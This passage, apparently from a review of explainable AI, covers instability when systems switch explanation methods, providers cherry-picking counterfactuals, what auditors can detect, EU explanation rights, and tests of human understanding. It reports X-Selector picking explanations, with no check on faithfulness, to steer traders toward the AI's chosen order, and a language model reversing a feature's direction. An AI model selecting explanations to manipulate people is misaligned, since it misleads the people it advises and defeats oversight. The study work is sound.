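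The study used two 60-day periods from the company's history. The forecast was right 75.0% of the time in one and 33.3% in the other, which is no better than guessing among three outcomes. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment in which players saw either all nine explanations or only those for the most probable forecast.

| | Accuracy 0.750 | Accuracy 0.333 |
|---|---|---|
| Players with X-Selector | 39 | 35 |
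| Players with all nine explanations | 39 | 31 |
| Players with explanations of the most probable forecast | 40 | 34 |
| How closely X-Selector's players followed the AI | more closely than both other groups | no more closely |
| How much money X-Selector's players made | generally more than both other groups | about as much as the third group, less than the second |

In the accurate period, X-Selector's players were behind the third group until day 16 and then overtook it. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that players in the inaccurate period noticed the forecasts were poor and stopped following them. The pattern of prices could also explain the difference between the periods, because each level of accuracy came from a single stretch of one company's share price. The researchers report no significance tests for the amounts of money, and the players with X-Selector took part after the comparison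 groups.

X-Selector's rule contains no term for faithfulness. Each day, GPT-4V wrote sentences justifying a rise, a fall and little change from the same chart, and X-Selector could use any of them that moved the player in the right direction. Around day 16, when prices were dropping steeply, it showed arguments for little change alongside arguments for a fall, which Fukuchi and Yamada think may have led people to sell more. Two players with the same forecast could also see different reasons for it if their first orders differed. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that adapt their assistance, found that almost no work addresses what a learned policy should be allowed to do, and to whom. One reasonable limit for X-Selector would be to remove false or unfaithful explanations before it chooses among the rest, although this would not settle whether guiding people this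 way is ethical.

### How switching makes explanations unstable

A system can be unstable even if every method it uses is stable. Let A and B be two explanation methods that use the same scale, and let x and x′ be two nearly identical applicants. Suppose that A and B differ by 0.8 on x, and that each changes by at most 0.05 between x and x′. The system uses A for x and B for x′. Since the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour,

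0.8 = ‖A(x) − B(x)‖ ≤ ‖A(x) − B(x′)‖ + ‖B(x′) − B(x)‖ ≤ ‖A(x) − B(x′)‖ + 0.05

The two applicants' explanations are therefore at least 0.75 apart. With either method alone, they would have been at most 0.05 apart. If the applicants' inputs are 0.01 apart, the explanation changes at most 5 times as much as the input with either method alone, but at least 75 times as much with the system.

The same thing could happen at Ana's bank. Suppose it uses LIME for applicants who score below 50 and SHAP for the rest, and reports each feature's share of the explanation. Ana scores 48, and the otherwise identical applicant who earns 31 scores 50.

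| Income's share of the explanation | Ana | Applicant who earns 31 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 22% | 22% |
| SHAP | 67% | 64% |
| What the bank tells each of them | 22% | 64% |

Income appears to matter nearly three times as much for the second applicant, although the formula treats both applicants the same way and neither method's result changed by more than 3 percentage points.

A system that chooses by quality score would switch methods wherever two have nearly equal scores. If the scores depend on random samples, it could also switch between two runs on the same application, making the explanations unrepeatable as well as unstable. ProfileXAI's published results can't show whether either problem occurs, because Corrales and colleagues score each method as if the system had used it for every patient, and they don't report how often the system chose each one. A simple test would apply a stability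 measure to the explanations the system actually delivers, then repeat the measurement with new seeds to see how much of the change is noise. None of the papers on these five kinds of system reports such a test.

Some of these jumps are appropriate. If Ana first asks how she compares with other applicants and then asks what she should change, the second explanation should differ from the first. Explanations can also change in form but not in content, as when a driving assistant gives the same reason in a sentence and then in a decision tree. The jumps cause problems when readers wrongly think that two explanations answer the same question. Ana and the other applicant would then conclude that the bank had judged them differently, and a regulator who compared their letters might suspect discrimination.

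### Remedies for switching

One remedy is to penalize switching, for example by keeping the current method unless another scores better by a clear margin. None of these papers tests this, but it should reduce the number of jumps, though not their size. As long as the system uses both methods, it must switch somewhere between the two kinds of applicant. If the methods differ by 0.8 at that point, applicants on either side of it will still receive explanations at least 0.75 apart. If the current method is the one used for the previous applicant, two identical people could also get different methods because of who applied before them.

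A penalty makes more sense within one person's use of a system, where the order of events is part of the situation. In their first study, Silva and colleagues used one form of explanation throughout each drive, partly because changing forms might itself have caused mistakes.

Using one method for the whole task removes the jumps. The experiments with drivers, doctors and traders all included a similar condition, with mixed results. Drivers did about as well with sentences alone as with the balanced system. Doctors did worse with constant supporting reasons than with reasons adapted to their trust. Traders did better with all nine explanations than with X-Selector when the forecasts were poor, but worse when they were good.

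A fixed method is reasonable when everyone has the same question, as the drivers did when deciding whether to trust a suggestion, but it works badly when people have different questions. If the bank always used SHAP, its explanations would be stable, but they would not tell Ana what to change. This is the best argument for adapting the method to the user's question, and it doesn't depend on personality differences or on any hope of influencing her.

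Researchers have tested averaging the methods more than any other remedy. If two methods estimate the same quantity, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. For example, if the true value is 10 and the methods give 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, but their average of 11 has a squared error of 1. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proves that an average does at least as well as the typical individual method, and found that it did better than each individual method tested on image classifiers. The average was also harder to manipulate by altering the image. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) instead weights the methods to improve robustness and faithfulness, and reports better results than any individual method. Because the procedure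 optimizes measures of this kind, good scores on them are less convincing than a test with people would be.

A blend can also replace a sudden switch with a gradual one. If the explanation is (1 − g) × A + g × B, and g depends on the input, the change between x and x′ is at most

0.05 + 0.8 × (change in g)

If g changes by 0.1 between the two applicants, their explanations differ by at most 0.13. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for AI models that blend the outputs of several internal components. The extra sensitivity is proportional to how much the weights change and how much the components differ.

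Averaging can mislead because explanation methods often estimate different quantities. Ana's LIME weight for income, 2, estimates the effect of earning another thousand, while her SHAP value, −20, reflects her difference from the average applicant. Their average, −9, measures neither. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, met this problem when they averaged rescaled SHAP and LIME scores for a model trained on 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but agreed poorly on the order, and the feature that LIME ranked first was eleventh for SHAP. Pratama and Tseng describe the averaged ranking as "not the consensus of anything" and suggest combining only the lists of features, without ranking them. That would avoid a misleading order, but it would also tell an applicant less.

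Unstable methods can spoil an average too. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) left LIME and SHAP out of its combined explanations for this reason.

Naming the method takes less work, but none of these papers tests whether it helps. "According to SHAP" would mean nothing to most customers, so the bank should say what the number measures, such as "Compared with the average applicant's, your income lowered your score by 20 points" or "Each extra thousand of income would add 2 points." The explanations would differ as much as before, but nobody would have reason to think they contradicted each other.

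A language model that writes the letter can still reverse a feature's direction, as GPT-4o mini did with employees' experience. Pratama and Tseng found the same error in an explanation by a smaller model. They recommend that a program check the directions in the text against the scores before anyone relies on the text.

The bank could also give everyone the same core explanation and adapt only the rest. The core of Ana's letter might be that she scored 48, needed 60, and could have made up the difference in any of three ways. The software could then add an answer to her question. Her adviser and the regulator would receive the same core, so they could check their additional information against it.

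*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study varied only the order of six sentences that explained a recommendation, such as a film or a concert. Participants had earlier written their own interpretations of four other situations, and software used these to estimate which kinds of information each person emphasized. It then put those kinds first in the new explanations. All 122 participants saw four explanations, each in a different order and for a different recommendation, and answered two questions about each.

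| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The participant's own profile | 86.5% |
| A language model that saw the profile and the sentences | 73.0% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% |
| The average profile of the other participants | 63.9% |

People understood more when the order suited them, but this had no detectable effect on whether they accepted the recommendation. Adapting an explanation can therefore help people understand it without pushing them towards a decision.

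A gain of more than 20 percentage points over the average profile is very large for a change of order, and it needs to be replicated in other settings. The explanations described the films and concerts, not the workings of a model, and people answered from memory, so some of the gain may come from better recall. Munduku and Negre also did not test whether people took the order as a ranking. If the result holds for loans, the bank could get much of the benefit of adapting its explanations by reordering the same true sentences for each customer, as long as the letter says that the order is not a ranking.

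## Providers who choose among valid explanations, and what an auditor can detect

A bank with several true explanations to choose from can give the one that helps its customer most or the one that suits the bank. If Ana's bank also sells debt counselling, it has a reason to mention only the counterfactual about debt, even though earning more or working longer would also have got her the loan. An auditor who checked the bank's letter against the formula would find that everything in it was true, but would not detect the motive.

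### Why a provider might choose selectively

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) adopts a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings from Bordt and colleagues. In a cooperative setting, the provider and the recipient want the same thing. For example, data scientists debugging their own company's model benefit from seeing many explanations. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. A refused loan applicant may want evidence of discrimination, which the bank would rather not supply. The same two parties can be in both settings at once, since the applicant and the bank both gain if she learns how to qualify for a loan, but the bank loses if she learns she has grounds to sue.

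Goethals and colleagues describe several motives for choosing selectively.

| Motive | Example |
|---|---|
| Hiding unfairness | A bank that favours one demographic group tells a refused applicant to double their income, although belonging to that group would have been enough |
| Avoiding blame | A carmaker attributes a crash to human error and leaves out a design flaw |
| Promoting a belief | A group that wants stricter immigration rules reports that a model of integration relies on language skills, and omits the role of government support |
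| Discouraging some applicants | An employer suggests easy changes to the people it prefers and impractical ones to older people |
| Making money | A recruiter tells an applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course |

These scenarios are hypothetical. Hiding unfairness, which researchers call fairwashing, is the most studied. It harms people who were refused on unfair grounds by keeping them from learning that they have a reason to contest the decision. The employer's model, by contrast, could be fair, with the discrimination entirely in the advice. An auditor who checked each letter for accuracy would miss it.

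### How much choice a provider has

Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual, and the others gave widely different answers. DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, and SEDC changed only the bank account. WIT changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank could therefore have included any feature in the explanation or left it out by switching algorithms. However, the inclusion of sex in WIT's answer would not have proved discrimination, because WIT also changed 13 other features.

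A provider can also keep the algorithm and change its settings. DiCE lets its user list the features that may appear in a counterfactual, so a bank that removes sex from the list will never produce an explanation that mentions it. If the algorithm has a random step, the bank can rerun it until it gets an explanation it likes. If one run in ten leaves out an awkward feature, the chance of getting at least one such explanation in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Customers would be less likely to notice a change of settings or seed than a switch of technique, which would give one customer a chart and another a sentence.

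All these methods leave the model unchanged. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes research showing that a provider can also alter the model so that it discriminates while its explanations look fair.

### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking in terms of a set of admissible explanations and a ranking. The set contains every counterfactual that the specified models and methods can produce for the case, and each random seed counts as a separate method. The ranking orders the set by some measure of quality and includes a rule for breaking ties. A reported explanation e is cherry-picked if it is not at the top:

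rank(e) > 1

In their example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. It would approve each of the following versions of her application.

| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
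| C | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the bank's rule is to report the option with the fewest changes, it has to report A, which would suggest to the applicant that her gender counted against her. The bank would be cherry-picking if it reported C to avoid this.

But suppose the bank looks at the five options first and then announces that it prefers the smallest distance. To calculate the distance, it rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five options is 0 and the highest is 1. A change of gender or job counts as 1. The two leading options then score

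A: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

C: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

C now ranks first, and the bank can say it followed a standard rule. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the bank leaves out the ranking it really used.

The new ranking also depends on B and E, which nobody would choose. Without them, the ages range only from 30 to 32, so one extra year counts as 0.5 instead of 0.2. C's distance rises to 1.122, and A ranks first again. A bank could therefore change the winner by adding poor options to the list, so an auditor should insist on a scale that doesn't depend on which options are listed.

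Under the definition, a provider that departs from its ranking is cherry-picking, whether or not it misleads anyone. Suppose the bank had announced long before that it would report only changes that applicants can make. This rule would be sensible for someone who wants to know what to do next, and the bank could follow it to C without cherry-picking. But the applicant might still conclude that her gender made no difference, so C could fail the requirement that compatible explanations create no false beliefs. A clerk who ignored the ranking to give her more practical advice, however, would be cherry-picking. To find out whether gender matters, an auditor has to recalculate her score with only her gender changed.

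### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues used a census dataset common in fairness research to simulate a provider who claimed to use an ordinary ranking but avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. They tested whether auditors with three different levels of access could detect this.

An auditor with full access has the model, the code, the seeds and the stated ranking. In this test, DiCE ran with ten seeds, producing ten candidate counterfactuals per case. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see that some were not the closest. When the provider claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. Ties are common because the number of changes is a small whole number, so a counterfactual that leaves sex unchanged often changes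 as few features as any other.

A small audit can clear a dishonest provider. If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 will contain none 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding one. The 8% comes from one model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. A discrepancy proves only that the provider departed from the stated procedure, perhaps through a software error. The auditor in this test compared scores. If the provider had committed to a rule for breaking ties, the auditor could also have checked whether each reported explanation was the one the rule required, and might have found more discrepancies.

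An auditor with partial access lacks some of these details, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, each time with and without the restriction on sensitive features. They averaged the number of changes over 500 cases. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes than the unrestricted ones. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so a smaller search space can by chance lead it to one with fewer changes. Results varied even more between versions of DiCE than between seeds.

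A good quality score is therefore no evidence that the provider selected explanations honestly. Selection may still be detectable, because these tests measured how good the explanations were, not what they mentioned. An auditor who can run the unrestricted software could count how often its explanations mention sex. If 2% normally do, the chance that none would mention it in 500 independent cases is about 1 in 24,000. Finding no mention in the provider's explanations for 500 such cases would reveal the restriction, and the auditor could then ask whether the provider had disclosed it.

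An auditor who sees only the explanations is in the weakest position. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if nothing restricts the models, methods or ranking. Any counterfactual could then have come from some model and some method, and the auditor can never rule out that a better counterfactual existed. Explanations alone therefore cannot prove that a provider is honest, but most real auditors know more than this. Suppose a bank says that its model is a weighted sum of income and gender. If it tells refused women to earn more and refused men to earn less, the claim must be false, because income has only one weight and cannot help women while it hurts men.

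At any level of access, an auditor can also detect cherry-picking more easily than rule it out. Finding one better explanation that the provider withheld is enough to detect it, but the auditor may have to check the entire set of valid explanations to rule it out.

### Customers who compare their letters

Customers who distrust a bank could pool the decisions and explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such a group could learn without access to the model. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule and a region around the customer's case in which the rule is supposed to hold. LIME and Anchor fit this description, but SHAP does not. To check a rule, the group needs other customers whose cases fall inside that region.

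To estimate reliably how often the explanations fail, the group needs a number of cases roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. If that region contains one applicant in a million, the group needs on the order of a million cases. Regions can shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d features in which a straight-line explanation for certain cases is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

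They conclude that groups of customers can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to the model. The example is artificial, and they accept that an auditor could check Anchor's rules on tables with few features. Their result also concerns estimates of the overall failure rate, so a group can still refute a particular counterfactual by finding one person who has exactly the figures it describes but was refused by the same model.

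### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because auditors can learn so little from quality scores, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting a provider's choices before it sees any results. Providers would disclose their settings, seeds and computing budgets so that auditors could repeat the calculation. Repeating it can confirm that an explanation could have come from the declared procedure, but it can't rule out that the provider tried other seeds before declaring one. Hinns and colleagues therefore also suggest declaring the seeds beforehand, or combining the results from several seeds.

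They also want each industry to agree on common methods and rankings, which would stop a bank from switching to a distance ranking once it had seen option A. Goethals and colleagues similarly want governments to lead such agreements and the people affected to have a say. But a bad standard would mislead everyone in the same way. If all banks agreed to report only changes that applicants can make, none would mention gender. Such a standard needs to be paired with a direct test of whether the model uses gender.

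Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a technical way to hold a provider to its procedure while keeping the model secret:

1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the model's weights but prevents the bank from replacing them later.
2. LIME's random numbers come from a value the bank committed to earlier combined with one the customer sends, so neither can choose the sample.
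3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a mathematical proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model.
4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

For small neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. The bank could no longer rerun LIME until it got an explanation it liked, but it could still try many settings before committing to one. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no protection if the model was corrupted before the bank committed to it.

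These safeguards seem to conflict with adaptive explanation methods, which must be free to give different people different explanations. The conflict is smaller if the bank uses a fixed rule for choosing an explanation and lets the explanations vary.

| Question | Explanation the bank commits to in advance |
|---|---|
| What should I change? | The top-ranked counterfactual among features the applicant can change |
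| How do I compare with other applicants? | SHAP values relative to the average applicant |
| Did my gender count against me? | The score recalculated with only gender changed |

If the bank records each question and answer, an auditor can replay the choice. This works less well for systems that learn from their users, because the rule changes with every piece of feedback. The bank would have to save the version of the system used for each letter.

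A rule for choosing explanations can be reproducible and still serve an unacceptable aim. X-Selector, which chose explanations to move traders towards the order the AI had selected, could give the same explanation in the same circumstances every time, and an auditor would find that it did what its designers declared. The rule therefore also has to limit what the system may try to achieve, for example by forbidding it to use the bank's profit when choosing an explanation.

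Goethals and colleagues argue that models simple enough for people to read directly deserve more attention for high-stakes decisions. Even with a one-line formula, Ana's bank can choose which counterfactual to mention, but an applicant who sees the formula can work out the others.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was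 very good.

The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result, might be sufficient. If the Austrian court confirmed that the real result differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

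The court said that the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the decision used. It did not consider a provider who chooses among several true counterfactuals. By the court's standard, option C would probably be inadequate on its own if the model used gender, because the applicant would not learn that it did.

The judgment also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This could give an official auditor much more access than a group of customers would have. An expert in the Austrian case had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's, so that she could check her explanation against other cases. The CJEU did not make such a list a general requirement, and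 left authorities and courts to weigh the disclosure of other people's data case by case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it matters most when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help. Article 86 is not on the Act's list of provisions that carry the largest fines, but member states must set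 penalties for any infringement.

The GDPR right already applies, but Article 86 of the AI Act probably gives people no usable right against a bank's current software. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, which did not move when the EU postponed other parts of the Act, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 86 unchanged but delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk. These systems include credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For most high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities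 have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

Neither the judgment nor Article 86 requires similar cases to be explained in the same way. Each gives a person a right to an explanation of the decision about them. A bank could give Ana a counterfactual and send SHAP values to a nearly identical applicant, and both letters could be lawful if they were accurate and clear. It could not give them contradictory accounts of whether income counted, because only one would describe the procedure it applied. But neither text expressly forbids an employer to give practical advice to the applicants it prefers and impractical advice to the rest, as long as all the advice is true. Anyone challenging this would probably have to rely on anti-discrimination law.

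## Testing whether people understand a model from varying explanations

An auditor can check Ana's letter against the bank's formula, but the formula does not show what she will conclude from the letter. If the bank tells her only about her debt, she may or may not decide that her income is irrelevant. Researchers can find out only by questioning people who have read the letter, and what they learn depends largely on the questions they ask.

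### Why ratings are not enough

Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the system. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that such ratings can be nearly the same for right and wrong answers. They showed 308 people a fictional chatbot's answers to factual questions, half of which were wrong. People rated how well the chatbot justified each answer, from 1 to 7. When the chatbot gave an explanation without sources, its right answers scored 5.52 and its wrong answers 5.51.

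Munduku and Negre cite experiments by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalized explanations made people more satisfied but helped them less with decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people's opinions of a system did not predict how well they performed with it. It also cites a warning about the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works.

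Another problem with using trust as a measure is that a good explanation of a bad model should reduce it. If the bank deducted points for age, a letter revealing this should make Ana trust the bank less.

Ratings do sometimes match understanding. In Munduku and Negre's study of sentence order, 63.1% of people said they had understood an explanation arranged to suit them, compared with 34.4% for the order based on the average profile. People also answered factual questions better with the personalised order. The researchers could tell that the ratings matched understanding only because they had asked those questions. Satisfaction ratings mostly measure plausibility, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes from faithfulness and from utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve what they want.

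Four kinds of test go further, because each compares people's answers or decisions with a known right answer.

| Test | What people do | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Predict the model's output | Would the bank accept Ana if she earned 36? |
| Comprehension | Answer questions about the explanation or the model | Does the bank's score depend on income? |
| Appropriate reliance | Decide whether to follow advice that is sometimes wrong | Should a clerk accept the software's verdict on this applicant? |
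| Decision value | Make decisions with and without the explanation | How many more applicants does an adviser send to the right lender? |

### Predicting what the model will do

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of simulatability test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. Counterfactual simulation suits Ana's case better because she already knows that the bank refused her and wants to know what would change the decision.

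Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind with 28 volunteers. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. The volunteers predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth wrote the follow-up questions in seven ways. The last column of the table shows Mayne and colleagues' measure, the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes.

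| Type of follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | 25% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% | 17% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% | 6% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 2% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0% |
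| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −5% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% | 5% |

With the explanations, the volunteers made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that increase may have come from seeing the same questions a second time. Even so, people who become much more confident but hardly more accurate risk being misled. A survey that measured only their confidence would have made the explanations look successful.

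Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations can help people understand a model, but their evidence comes mostly from language models acting as observers. The stronger of their two model observers gained about 15 percentage points on average and the weaker one about 31. The models could mark an answer as impossible to infer, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, the model observer matched the person's prediction only about 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues' more favourable results also came from model observers and may not hold for people.

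The volunteers' notes suggest why the type of question matters. They did well when the follow-up question used a criterion stated in the explanation, but badly when it changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. A persuasive detail could also mislead them. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one person assumed that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

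A researcher could therefore make the same letter look excellent or useless through the choice of test questions. "Owing 4 thousand less would have been enough" is very helpful for predicting the bank's decisions about smaller debts, but no help with different incomes. Mayne and colleagues describe three poor ways to choose test questions. Changing one feature at a time doesn't test whether the observer understands how features combine. Random changes can produce cases that make no sense. Cases that differ too much from the original end up testing something else. For example, the observer might see a model answer that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, then have to predict its answer on whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To avoid these problems, they used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features, and included a mix of outcomes. The bank could do the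 same with real applicants who resemble Ana, including some it accepted.

The model's answers must also be steady enough to predict. Karvonen and colleagues ran each prompt many times and counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. They left out the edits in between. Anyone with access to the model could run the altered case instead of predicting the result, as they also point out, so good predictions are valuable in these tests mainly as a sign of understanding.

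### Asking about the explanation or about the model

Comprehension questions are simpler to write. In Munduku and Negre's study, some questions concerned a single fact and others required combining at least two. When the order of the sentences suited the reader, people answered 89.3% of the single-fact questions and 83.6% of the others correctly. With the average profile's order, they answered 68.9% and 59.0% correctly.

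These questions show whether people understood what they read, but a person could answer all of them correctly after reading a false explanation. For example, "How much less would Ana have to owe, according to the letter?" tests only whether the reader understood the letter. Only a question about the model itself, such as "Would a higher income have helped her?", can show that a reader was left with a false belief after reading a true letter. To mark the answers to such questions, researchers need to know how the model behaves.

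### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

People rely on an AI appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. It's important to measure how often they do each, because someone who follows all advice scores perfectly on the first measure and someone who rejects all advice scores perfectly on the second.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, each person answered eight questions with Theta's help. Theta answered half of the questions correctly. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

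| What came with Theta's answer | People followed right answers | People followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people followed wrong answers more than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less.

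Average accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. People gave the right answer 47.7% of the time with explanations alone, compared with 44.5% when they saw only Theta's answer. Explanations look helpful by that measure only because Theta was right often enough for the benefit of extra trust to outweigh the harm. If Theta had been wrong nine times out of ten, the same changes in behaviour would have made people less accurate.

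Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Without an explanation, they followed wrong answers about 73% of the time, so the contradictions roughly cancelled the increase in overreliance that explanations caused.

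These contradictions arose naturally in three questions. Kim and colleagues did not create them or assign them at random, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Each contradiction also contained the right answer. Anyone who divided 213 by 430 could see that Brazil has about half the continent's people, and the other two explanations also included the fact that refuted them. People may have responded to that fact more than to the inconsistency. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether inconsistency would also make people reject good advice.

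Reliance is also different from understanding. Theta's explanations were arguments that an answer was true and did not describe how a model had reached it. A person could reject every wrong answer by checking the sources while knowing nothing about the model.

### How much an explanation could help, and how much it did

If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been little to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities with three quantities:

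possible gain = R(all information) − R(no information)

gain still available = R(all information) − R(people's unaided decisions)

actual gain = people's score with the explanation − people's score without it

R is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who has only the information in brackets, and makes the best possible use of it.

Suppose financial advisers have to predict whether a bank will accept each of 100 applicants, and it accepts 60. An ideal adviser who knew nothing about the individuals would always predict acceptance and be right 60% of the time. With the full applications, the ideal adviser would always be right, so the possible gain is 40 percentage points. Now suppose real advisers are right 75% of the time without explanations, and an ideal adviser who saw only their predictions could do no better than follow them. That leaves a possible gain of 25 points. If explanations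 raise the real advisers' accuracy to 80%, they gain 5 points, a fifth of what was possible.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation does not help an ideal decision-maker who already has the full input. The software calculates the explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation cannot add information about the case. Explanations help only because people cannot extract all the information from the input themselves.

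The researchers used these measures to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Heatmaps made with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 10. Most of LIME's benefit may therefore not have depended on which words it highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. A study that compares different explanations needs a random control like this one to show that their content matters.

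The second experiment asked people to judge whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Its explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements had missed, and the gains ranged from −2 to +1 points. One version, which switched between explaining the AI's preferred answer and explaining both answers, gained 1 point for books and lost 1 for beer. This is weak evidence against adapting explanations, since no kind of explanation helped much in this task.

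The same measures can apply to knowledge of a model if the decision is about the model. In another demonstration, a language model took the place of people and judged whether a model had learned from toxic comments. But the measures average over all cases, so they could miss a false belief that badly harms a few applicants if the explanation improves most predictions.

### Whether people read the explanations

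All these tests rely on people paying attention. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students in Portugal would drop out. Each of the 283 participants in the analysis made 15 predictions, and after each one saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. Most also saw an explanation of the suggestion. In some explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people shown it did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than 5 seconds before making their final choice.

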